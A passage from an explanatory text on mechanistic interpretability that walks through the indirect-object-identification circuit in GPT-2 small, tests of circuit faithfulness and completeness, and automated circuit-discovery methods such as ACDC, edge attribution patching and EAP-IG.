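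3. Run the original sentence once more, overwriting only those queries with the saved ones. Let everything that follows recompute, and measure the change in the logit difference.

Because the other heads are frozen in the second step, the sender can affect the receivers only directly or through MLP blocks. If the receiver is instead the final state of the residual stream, the method measures the sender's direct effect on the logits. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

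### From the answer back to the repeated name

Wang and colleagues hypothesized that the network lists the names, strikes out any that repeat and outputs the one that is left. They looked for these three steps in reverse order, starting with the heads that directly affect the logits. A label such as 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero. Patching the direct path from 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 to the logits sharply lowered the logit difference. Patching the path from 10.7 or 11.10 raised it, so these two heads normally work against the right answer.

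From the final "to", the three helpful heads give an average of 59% of their attention to "Mary". Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads copy whichever name they attend to, and called them name movers. They first checked this on 500 sentences and found that the more attention a head gave to a name, the more its output pointed in the direction of that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

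The second test used the network's weights. They took the residual stream $x$ at a name, just after the first MLP block, and calculated which logits the head would produce if it attended to that name and nothing else. Leaving out layer normalisation, this is

$$W_U\,W_{OV}\,x$$

where $W_{OV}$ is the matrix that converts what a head attends to into what it writes, and $W_U$ converts the stream into logits. The "copy score" is how often the name itself is among the five highest logits. All three name movers scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%. For 10.7 and 11.10, they reversed the sign of the output to test whether the heads suppress the name they attend to. The score was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head, and they called these heads negative name movers.

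Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the keys at the first two names can't depend on which name repeats. The difference therefore probably comes from the query at the final "to". By path patching into the name movers' queries, they identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". They called these the S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject.

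From the final position, the S-inhibition heads give about half of their attention to the second "John". They could be passing on either the name to avoid or the position where that name first appeared. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues wrote sentences that altered one signal at a time. Swapping the first two names while keeping John as the giver reverses the position but not the name. Replacing both names with random ones, in the same pattern, keeps the position but makes the name signal irrelevant. They then patched the four heads' outputs from these sentences into the original and measured the logit difference:

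| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The six results are close to a simple sum,

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

where $p$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, random or reversed name. The average error is about 7% of the original logit difference. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name, which is a departure from the algorithm as stated. The network removes "John" mainly by avoiding the place where "John" first appeared.

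That information must reach the second "John" before the S-inhibition heads can pick it up. Wang and colleagues used path patching again, now into the S-inhibition heads' values (the vectors that a head mixes together and passes on), and found four heads with a clear effect. Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" to the first. If these "duplicate token heads" detect repetition, they should also do so in text without names. Wang and colleagues tested this on sequences of 100 random tokens, with each sequence repeated once. The two heads were among the three that attended most strongly to a token's earlier occurrence.

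The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". This is typical of induction heads, which earlier research had identified as a way for transformers to continue repeated text. After "John went", an induction head helps predict "went" the next time "John" appears. It relies on a previous token head, which adds information about each token to the position after it, so the induction head can attend to a position that follows "John".

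If this account is right, the circuit should also contain previous token heads. Path patching into the induction heads' keys at "went" found two candidates, heads 2.2 and 4.11. On the random sequences, these were the two heads that attended most strongly to the preceding token, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five heads for induction.

In a final test, Wang and colleagues patched in the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads from sentences with the position signal altered. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. The duplicate token and induction heads therefore supply the position signal and almost none of the name signal. The S-inhibition heads may get the name directly from the second "John", since they attend to it.

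The full circuit has 26 heads. They make up 1.1% of all head-position pairs, counting each head only at the token positions where it acts.

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Mainly attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" | Marks "went" as following "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals the repetition and its position |
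| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" | Signals the repetition and its position |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Final "to" | Varies | Replaces the name movers when they are missing |

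The evidence is weaker for some rows than others. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have less distinct attention patterns, and Wang and colleagues included them because they affect the S-inhibition heads' keys. The researchers also didn't work out how the induction heads' output comes to signal position.

### Backup heads

Each job in the circuit has several heads, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any. They knocked out all three name movers at once, expecting the network to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching with those heads knocked out, they found that other heads were now writing the right name. They selected the eight that had an effect above 2% and didn't already belong to another class, and called them backup name movers. They call this selection somewhat arbitrary, but report that the exact choice made little difference to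 the circuit's behaviour.

In the undamaged network, four of the eight heads behave much like weak name movers and two attend equally to both names. After the damage, both negative name movers opposed the right answer less, and one of them, head 10.7, began to support it.

This is a serious problem for anyone who measures a component's importance by removing it. A researcher who tested only the three name movers together would have concluded that they hardly matter. Heimersheim and Nanda are less worried, because backup is usually only partial. They cite a study of another language model in which backup made up for about 70% of the loss, leaving an effect large enough to notice.

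Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of the network. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues offer a different explanation for part of the effect in *Copy Suppression* (2023). They studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it mainly prevents indiscriminate copying. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses "love", which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output.

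In the Mary and John sentence, the name movers predict a word that has already appeared, so head 10.7 suppresses it. When the name movers are removed, there is much less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues calculate that the two negative heads account for 39% of the compensation after this removal. They also found copy suppression in models trained without dropout, so this part of the effect doesn't depend on dropout.

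Ahmad and colleagues tested whether the remaining heads really wait for a failure. They gradually reversed the signal from name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and measured how much each later head contributed to the right answer. A head that switched on in an emergency would contribute a constant amount at first and then suddenly more. For seven of the ten heads they tested, the contribution instead changed steadily with the dose:

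$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\text{own}$ is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the name movers. The slope $\gamma$ was negative for all seven heads, meaning each contributes less when the name movers' signal is stronger. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Two of the other three heads barely responded. The third, 11.10, responded along a curve, which became a straight line when Ahmad and colleagues also controlled 10.7.

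They conclude that these heads oppose the name movers all the time, and that an ablation only reduces that opposition. Five doses between 1 and −1 can't prove that the relationship is exactly linear, but they make a sudden switch unlikely for these seven heads. If they are right, "backup" describes what we see after an ablation better than it describes what the heads normally do.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

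To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with an average and ran the network. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference that circuit $C$ achieves in this way, and $F(M)$ the average for the full model. The circuit is faithful if

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. The model scored 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the full logit difference.

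A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a network contains two separate pathways, $C_1$ and $C_2$, that each work out the answer, and the network is right if either one succeeds (an OR). A researcher who finds only $C_1$ will measure perfect faithfulness, because $C_1$ is enough on its own. The researcher can detect the omission only by removing $C_1$ from both the circuit and the full model. The circuit is then empty and fails, while the model still succeeds through $C_2$.

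This is the idea behind completeness. A circuit is complete if, for every set $K$ of its nodes, the incompleteness score

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small, where $C \setminus K$ means the circuit without $K$ and $M \setminus K$ means the model without $K$. In the OR example, choosing $K = C_1$ gives a large score. The name movers and backup heads are a real case. If the circuit had no backup heads, removing the name movers would ruin it but cost the model only 5%.

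*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) looked for such structures throughout the circuit and sorted its connections into AND gates, OR gates and "adders", which sum their inputs. The inputs to an AND gate nearly always came from heads with different functions, while OR gates usually connected functions in nearby layers.

Faithfulness and completeness don't prevent a researcher from including useless nodes. Minimality requires that for every node $v$ there is some set $K$ of other nodes in the circuit for which

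$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. Removing $K$ first is necessary because of redundancy. If the circuit contains both $C_1$ and $C_2$, then removing a node from $C_1$ makes no difference until $C_2$ is gone.

Every head in Wang and colleagues' circuit passed the test, though some only barely. With the other three S-inhibition heads already removed, removing head 8.10 lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. For two of the backup heads, even with the best set the researchers reported already removed, removing the head lowered the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop of about 1% of the full model's logit difference.

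The completeness test gave a worse result. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues sampled them. Random subsets gave small incompleteness scores, and so did removing one class of heads at a time. They then built subsets greedily, at each step choosing a random selection of candidate heads and adding the one that most increased the score. The highest score this produced was 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. One such subset contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. The high scores show that the circuit is missing something, but these mixtures of heads are hard to interpret and don't show what it is.

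Wang and colleagues also compared their full 26-head circuit with a naive 13-head version that had no backup heads or negative name movers. The naive circuit was at least as faithful, with a faithfulness score of 0.1. This may be because backup heads push the logit difference up and negative heads push it down, so leaving out both has little effect on the average. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that the naive circuit was incomplete, which is evidence that the full circuit is better. But when a greedy search selected which heads to remove, the two circuits did about equally badly.

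### Sentences that repeat both names

An explanation should also predict what happens on new inputs. If the network finds the answer by looking for the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names repeat. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away. The model wrongly preferred "John" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the increase wasn't caused simply by adding a sentence.

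So the model depends on repetition, but the three-step algorithm can't be the whole explanation. The algorithm, taken literally, would remove both names and leave nothing to output, yet the model still ranked the right name higher about three times out of four.

Wang and colleagues tested only the full model on these sentences. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, later ran the circuit on similar ones. Because the circuit supposedly implements the algorithm, they expected it to fail. It did better than the model instead:

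| Sentences | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Mary mentioned twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Mary mentioned three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

This happened because of how researchers run a circuit. Wang and colleagues had included the duplicate token and induction heads only at the second "John", since no other name repeated in their sentences. At every other position, including the second "Mary", the test replaces these heads' outputs with averages. The circuit therefore receives a repetition signal only for John's name, which reveals the answer. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the circuit it attends mostly to "John".

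When Nainani and colleagues traced new circuits for these sentences, they found all the same heads, with extra connections from the additional words. So the heads' roles seem fairly general, even though the published list of positions works only for the original pattern.

### What the circuit leaves out

The circuit contains only attention heads, but the MLP blocks keep running whenever researchers test it, so the 26 heads are not enough to do the task alone. Wang and colleagues found that knocking out the first MLP block reversed the model's preference between the names. Knocking out any other single block made little difference, but knocking out all the blocks after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The study doesn't explain what these later blocks do together, or why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

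The circuit explains the model's mistakes poorly. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, collected 884 sentences out of 100,000 on which GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name. The circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the other 84.8% of the sentences the model got wrong, the circuit gave the right answer. The average logit difference doesn't show this because errors are so rare.

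Zhang and colleagues then searched for missing heads. In a new set of sentences, adding 63 head-position pairs raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind never raised agreement on errors above 41.3%.

The original circuit left out the effect of the object that John gives. In the 137 sentences whose errors the larger circuit newly reproduced, Zhang and colleagues replaced the information from the object's position with the information for "snack", which restored the right answer in 107 of them. Much of the effect passed through the S-inhibition heads, so the word "bone" or "drink" can influence which name the network avoids, which the three-step algorithm gives no reason to expect. A related effect may have made "the keys" so difficult in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's sentences.

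It's also unclear how much of the circuit exists in other models. Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium and found a small set of heads that directly affect the logits, but not all of them attend to the names. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) compared six models, including Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, but didn't look for matching heads. In each model, it found a small set of directions in the activations that could reverse the choice of name. The difference between the average activations for the two answers, the simplest kind of probe direction, reversed the choice only partly in GPT-2 small and hardly at all in the other five.

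## Scoring every connection automatically

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by choosing which paths to patch at each stage. If we count a head's query, key and value as separate inputs, GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, too many to test by hand. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues break a circuit study into three steps. The researcher first picks a behaviour, a dataset and a metric, then decides what counts as a node, and finally patches repeatedly to remove every connection the behaviour doesn't need.

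Conmy and colleagues automate only the third step. A person still has to make the choices that define the task and work out what the surviving components do. The later methods also leave this work to a person. They produce a list of edges or components, sometimes with scores, but never a label such as "name mover".

### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), starts with a circuit $H$ equal to the full graph $G$ and removes edges from it. To run $H$, the network processes the original sentence, but every edge outside $H$ carries its activation from the counterfactual sentence. ACDC measures how much this changes the output using the KL divergence between the full network's output and the circuit's, averaged over the dataset.

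1. Set $H = G$, and order the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. Take the next node $v$, and pick an edge $w \to v$ that leads into it.
3. Remove that edge temporarily and run the network again.
4. Remove the edge permanently if the divergence has risen by less than a threshold $\tau$, that is, if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(G \,\|\, H\setminus\{w\to v\}\big) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

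5. Otherwise put it back. Repeat for every edge into $v$, then move on to the next node.

Wang and colleagues also worked backwards from the output, which saves time. Once a component has lost all its outgoing edges, its inputs can't affect the answer, so there is no need to test the edges into it.

The best result was on a task called Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. Earlier researchers had traced the circuit for this task by hand. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the hand-traced circuit, and they covered all five of its component types.

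Other settings gave worse results. One difficulty is that the threshold $\tau$ limits the damage from each removal but not the total. After $n$ removals, the divergence can have risen by almost $n\tau$, so the researcher still has to test the finished circuit.

ACDC's results also depend on the metric. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference on the Mary and John sentences, ACDC missed the negative name movers, because removing a head that opposes the right answer raises this difference, which counts as an improvement. With KL divergence, ACDC found them only at very small thresholds. On another task, where the model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation (its "docstring"), ACDC did well with the task's own metric.

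The choice of replacement values can matter even more. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers whose weights implement a known program, so they knew the correct circuit. ACDC recovered it perfectly at any threshold when they replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly with counterfactual activations, which are usually the safer choice.

In one experiment, the order in which ACDC tested the edges into a node changed the result. We should expect this if two edges carry the same information, because ACDC removes whichever one it tests first, which makes the other essential.

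ACDC needs about one forward pass for each edge it tests. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, ran it on ten behaviours in GPT-2 small and counted between 3,401 and 19,940 passes per behaviour. The number of passes grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, because a graph with $n$ nodes has at most $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of nodes to connect. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, overstate this growth as exponential. Even quadratic growth requires a lot of compute for a large model, where each pass also takes longer.

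### Estimating every effect from one gradient

Syed and colleagues avoid most of this cost by estimating the effect of patching each edge instead of measuring it. Their method is edge attribution patching, or EAP. Let $e$ be the activation that an edge carries on the original sentence, $e'$ its value on the counterfactual, and $L$ the metric, such as the logit difference. The true effect of patching the edge is $L(e') - L(e)$. A first-order Taylor expansion around the original activation gives

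$$L(e') \approx L(e) + (e'-e)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}$$

so the estimated effect is

$$(e'-e)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}$$

The gradient $\partial L/\partial e$ is the rate at which the metric changes when the activation changes slightly. EAP assumes that this rate stays constant as the activation moves to its counterfactual value.

One backward pass is enough for all the edges because the input $z_v$ to a component $v$ is a sum of everything that earlier components have written. A small change to any term in the sum has the same effect as an equal change to the sum itself, so all the edges into $v$ share one gradient. If $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the outputs of component $u$ on the two sentences, then

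$$\text{score}(u\to v) = (a'_u - a_u)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v}$$

A forward pass on each sentence supplies the outputs, and a backward pass on the original supplies the gradients. Each of the 32,000 scores then takes only one dot product. Syed and colleagues take the absolute value of each score, average over many pairs of sentences, and keep the $k$ highest-scoring edges. Because of the absolute value, an edge that harms the answer can rank as high as one that helps it.

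EAP can't use KL divergence from the network's original output as its metric. EAP takes the gradient before any patching, when the output still matches the original and the divergence is 0. KL divergence can't be negative, so this is a minimum, where the gradient is zero, and every edge would get a score of 0.

Syed and colleagues checked the estimates against true activation patching on the docstring task, which they chose because the model is small. The agreement was poor: a straight line relating the two sets of scores explained only 27% of the variance ($R^2 = 0.27$). The line's slope was 0.531, from which they conclude that EAP makes effects look about twice as large as they are. For individual outliers, they also moved each activation gradually from its original value to its counterfactual one. The metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope overestimated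 the total change.

Surprisingly, EAP recovered known circuits better than ACDC, even though it poorly approximates the patching that ACDC actually performs. The test measures how well a method separates the edges in a hand-traced circuit from all the others. The three tasks were Mary and John, Greater-Than and docstring. EAP scored highest on two of them, and ACDC with KL divergence scored higher on the third.

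Part of the explanation may be that ranking edges doesn't require accurate effect sizes. On the Mary and John sentences, only six edges outside the hand-traced circuit had a score beyond ±0.25. ACDC also makes errors, since an early removal affects every later test. Its measurements still helped on the docstring task, where Syed and colleagues got better results by running EAP and then ACDC on the remaining edges than by running EAP alone.

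The other part of the explanation is that the test itself is weak. Conmy and colleagues warn that hand-traced circuits probably include unnecessary edges and leave out important ones. The hand-traced circuit for Mary and John has 1,041 edges in their encoding. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) shows that EAP can find nearly all the components of a hand-traced circuit and still miss the connections they need to do the task. The smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-traced Mary and John circuit was 0% faithful, and the corresponding circuit for Greater-Than was 51% faithful.

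Overlap with the circuit found by activation patching doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. The same paper compared circuits of around 250 edges on a subject-verb agreement task. EAP's circuit overlapped more with the activation-patching circuit than a rival method's did, but it was much less faithful.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

That rival method was EAP-IG, which the paper introduced. It deals with cases where the slope at the starting point is a bad guide to the rest of the curve. Suppose an edge carries a single number $e$, and the metric is

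$$L(e) = 1-(1-e)^2$$

The number $e$ is 1 on the original sentence and 0 on the counterfactual. Patching the edge changes the metric from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the slope, $2(1-e)$, is 0 at $e=1$, so the EAP score is $(0-1)\times 0 = 0$, and a researcher relying on it would discard an edge that has a large effect. Something similar can happen in an attention head that already gives nearly all its weight to one token, because a small change to its query makes almost no difference even when a large one would redirect the head completely.

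Integrated gradients (the "IG" in the name) starts from an exact identity. The total change in a smooth function equals the sum of its slopes along the way:

$$L(e')-L(e) = (e'-e)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\big(e+\alpha(e'-e)\big)\,d\alpha$$

In practice, we approximate the integral by averaging the slope at a few points. Dividing the path from 1 to 0 into five steps and taking the middle of each gives:

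| Value of $e$ | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope $2(1-e)$ | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The average slope is 1.0, and multiplying by $(0-1)$ gives −1, the true effect. The match is exact because the slope changes at a constant rate. Taking the slope at the far end of each step instead of the middle would give −1.2.

A separate path for every edge would cost more than simply patching them all. EAP-IG therefore uses one path for the whole network. It moves the input embeddings from the original sentence $x$ to the counterfactual $x'$ in $m$ steps, runs the network forwards and backwards at each step, and averages the gradients:

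$$\text{score}(u\to v) = (a'_u-a_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v}\bigg|_{x+\alpha_k(x'-x)}$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the position of step $k$ along the path, from 0 to 1. Because every activation in the network changes at once, the identity no longer guarantees that an edge's score equals the effect of patching that edge alone. EAP-IG is still an approximation, but it does not depend entirely on the slope at one end of the path.

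Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, notes that estimating such an integral accurately might take a very large number of steps, but five work quite well in practice. Mueller and colleagues also describe a variant that moves the activations of one layer at a time instead of the input. This multiplies the number of steps by the number of layers, so five steps become sixty in GPT-2 small. Either version takes far less computation than 32,000 patched runs.

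Scoring edges this way takes little compute, which makes new kinds of study possible. Sun scored the more than 79,000 edges of Gemma-2 2B separately for 64 kinds of addition problem. Measuring each edge exactly by patching it would have taken about five million runs, even with only one example of each kind.

Averaging also makes KL divergence usable, because its gradient is zero at the original sentence but generally not at the other points on the path. Khadka ran EAP-IG with both KL divergence and the logit difference. There were problems with both metrics, but which behaviours were affected depended on the metric.

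Building a circuit from the scores requires a rule for choosing edges. The simplest rule keeps the top $k$ edges, but some of these may lead to components with no remaining connection to the output. A greedy search avoids this by starting at the output and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into the part already chosen.

### Learning which edges to keep

A different approach treats the choice of edges as a training problem. Each edge gets a mask value $m_e$ between 0 and 1, and carries a mixture of its two activations:

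$$m_e\,e + (1-m_e)\,e'$$

A mask value of 1 leaves the edge intact, and 0 replaces its activation with the counterfactual one. The network's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the masks to minimise

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{full network}\,\|\,\text{masked network}) + \lambda\sum_e m_e$$

The first term keeps the output close to the original, and the second pushes mask values towards 0. A larger $\lambda$ gives a smaller circuit. At the end, the researcher rounds each mask value to 0 or 1.

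Conmy and colleagues adapted an early method of this kind, Subnetwork Probing, which learns masks for components, whereas edge pruning learns them for edges. Uniform gradient sampling randomly ablates edges during training, choosing those with lower mask values more often. Its inventors also proposed learning the value that replaces an ablated edge's original value, so that ablation does as little unnecessary harm as possible.

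Unlike EAP, these methods adjust all the edges together, so they can account for how the value of keeping one edge depends on which others remain. However, Mueller and colleagues found that uniform gradient sampling needed too much memory to run on their larger models. A mask also has as many adjustable numbers as there are edges, so training may build a circuit that reproduces the behaviour without revealing how the network normally produces it.

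Conmy and colleagues found some evidence that these methods can find circuits that don't exist. They ran the methods on a task about continuing repeated text, using both the trained network and a reset one that lacked the trained network's ability. All the methods came much closer to the original output on the trained network than on the reset one. But Subnetwork Probing also made progress on the reset network with zero ablations, and some progress with counterfactual activations. They conclude that Subnetwork Probing is somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist. Flexible probes and DAS raise the same concern.

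### Correcting the approximation

Several researchers have kept the single backward pass but changed how it treats nonlinear steps. An ordinary gradient uses the local slope, which may be zero even when the output depends heavily on the input. Relevance-based methods, such as relevance patching (RelP), replace that slope with a rule for dividing a step's output among its inputs. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that RelP improves faithfulness in circuit discovery, but leaves it out of the paper's comparison because it works at a different level of detail.

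Zhang and Wang instead add the next term of the Taylor expansion. For a component whose activation changes from $a$ to $a+\delta$,

$$L(a+\delta)-L(a) = \nabla L\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{T}H\delta + \text{remainder}$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The first term is ordinary attribution patching, and the second corrects for the curve's bend. In the example with $L(e)=1-(1-e)^2$, the second derivative is −2 and $\delta$ is −1. The correction is $\tfrac12\times(-2)\times(-1)^2=-1$, which turns the mistaken estimate of 0 into the true effect. Nobody needs to build the whole matrix, because differentiating $\nabla L\cdot\delta$ gives the product $H\delta$ directly.

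Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the component's own activation function doesn't give the right correction, though it is much easier to compute. The curvature that matters comes from the rest of the network's response. It was 2 to 66 times larger than the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it ($r=0.04$). A correction based on local curvature gave errors above 750%.

To evaluate the full correction, they measured the average error in the scores of the five components with the largest true effects, expressed as a percentage of the range of true effects. The table shows four of their fourteen comparisons. When one correction isn't enough, the method can divide the change into several smaller steps and correct each one.

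| Model and task | Uncorrected | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Mary and John | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, Mary and John | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too costly |
| Gemma-2 9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | Too costly |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |

The single-step correction reduced the error by 4% to 92% in thirteen of the fourteen comparisons. (The paper's text gives a range of 72–90% for attention heads, which doesn't match its table.) In the other, on Pythia-410M, it more than doubled the error because the change in activation was too large for a quadratic curve to approximate well. The results on factual questions are the most discouraging, since even five steps left errors of 32% or more in every model.

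The integrated gradients in this table follow a separate path for each head, which Zhang and Wang estimate would take about 25 GPU-days per task on the largest models. EAP-IG uses a single path, so it needs much less compute, and Mueller and colleagues ran it on Llama-3.1 8B. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the second-order correction is the only practical improvement at that size.

Better scores can recover components that attribution patching ranks too low. Head 4.11, a previous token head in Wang and colleagues' circuit, ranks 7th by true patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moves it up to 12th. On the Greater-Than task in GPT-2, five-step correction raised the overlap with the true top five heads from 70.1% to 83.2%.

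Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the scores that seem unreliable. Their reliability measure is

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{T}H\delta|}{2\,|\nabla L\cdot\delta|}$$

which is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. Anyone who has calculated it has already calculated the single-step correction, so being selective can save work only on the multi-step version. There is also a simpler alternative. By the paper's accounting, the single-step correction takes two backward passes per head and sentence, whereas patching that head exactly takes one forward pass. It's hard to see why a researcher with a short list of doubtful heads would correct the estimates instead of measuring the effects.

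The correction also applies to heads and neurons, and Zhang and Wang did not test it on edges. Accuracy on heads and neurons doesn't necessarily carry over to edges. By their measure, GIM, which adjusts how gradients pass through attention, had larger errors than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. They don't regard this as a refutation of GIM, because it aims to produce faithful circuits of edges.

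### Working without counterfactual sentences

All these methods depend on the choice of counterfactual. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, try to do without one. They write 100 examples of a task and five paraphrases of each, and compute the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the network's weights rather than its activations. They assume that the gradients for different paraphrases share a few directions that reflect the task, while the effects of wording vary between paraphrases.

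The method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, first averages each example's gradients over its paraphrases. Then, for the attention weights and the MLP weights of each layer separately, it uses a singular value decomposition to find the main directions of the 100 averaged gradients. It keeps enough directions to account for 95% of the gradients' energy. A component's score is the product of two measures, how consistently the gradients in its layer point the same way and how much of the main directions falls on that component's weights.

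Zhang and colleagues tested the method on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and its rankings were about as good as those of EAP and EAP-IG. On the Mary and John sentences, all ten of its top-ranked heads belonged to Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit, as did EAP-IG's top ten. Simpler scores that used only the size or only the consistency of the same gradients did worse on all six tasks in the main comparison, so the decomposition probably helps.

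The method ranks 144 heads and 24 MLP weight matrices but doesn't show which component feeds which. The researchers still have to define the task, since the loss on the Mary and John sentences compares the right name with a wrong one. They also still need counterfactual sentences to test the ranking, but the ranking itself doesn't depend on those sentences.

### Training a network to prune

Every method so far starts from scratch on each new behaviour. Khadka used reinforcement learning to train a separate pruning network to find circuits in GPT-2 small, hoping that what it learned on some behaviours would carry over to others. EAP-IG first reduces the graph to 3,000 edges. The pruning network can then cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges at once, cut all of a component's remaining outgoing edges, or stop. It gets a reward for making the circuit smaller and a large penalty if the circuit's faithfulness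 drops below a target.

Khadka measures faithfulness as

$$f = 1-\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{circuit})}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{every edge cut})}$$

so a perfect circuit scores 1. After training on twelve variants of three behaviours, the pruning network could find circuits for seven new ones without further training, with faithfulness of at least 0.826. The table compares circuit sizes, in edges, for four behaviours on which both ACDC and the pruning network reached 0.9. The last two behaviours were new, and for those the pruning network had some extra training.

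| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG, greedy search | Pruning network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Greater-Than | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 67 | 100 | 390 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | Not reached with 3,000 | 290 |

ACDC found smaller circuits on nine of the ten behaviours that Khadka compared. On the tenth, naming a country's capital, the faithfulness of its circuits never rose above 0.72. The comparison is slightly unfair to the pruning network, whose circuits were often more faithful than they needed to be (0.96 on Mary and John, against ACDC's 0.90).

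Each search by the pruning network takes about 2,500 forward passes, fewer than ACDC needs. But the initial training took about 600,000 passes, and each new behaviour took about 40,000 more, which is more than ACDC's entire search. Khadka acknowledges that the method saves no computation overall and presents it as evidence that a network can learn to discover circuits.

Between 30% and 50% of the edges that the study's pruning network kept had EAP-IG scores too low for a top-scoring circuit of the same size. Deleting those edges reduced faithfulness on nine of the ten behaviours. EAP-IG had therefore ranked many useful edges below less useful ones.

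### Effects that don't add up

Better approximations can't solve this problem completely, because exact activation patching also tests edges one at a time. A circuit requires removing thousands of edges together, and the combined effect need not equal the sum of the separate ones. To second order, patching edges $i$ and $j$ together has the effect

$$\Delta_{ij} \approx \Delta_i+\Delta_j+\delta_i^{T}H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

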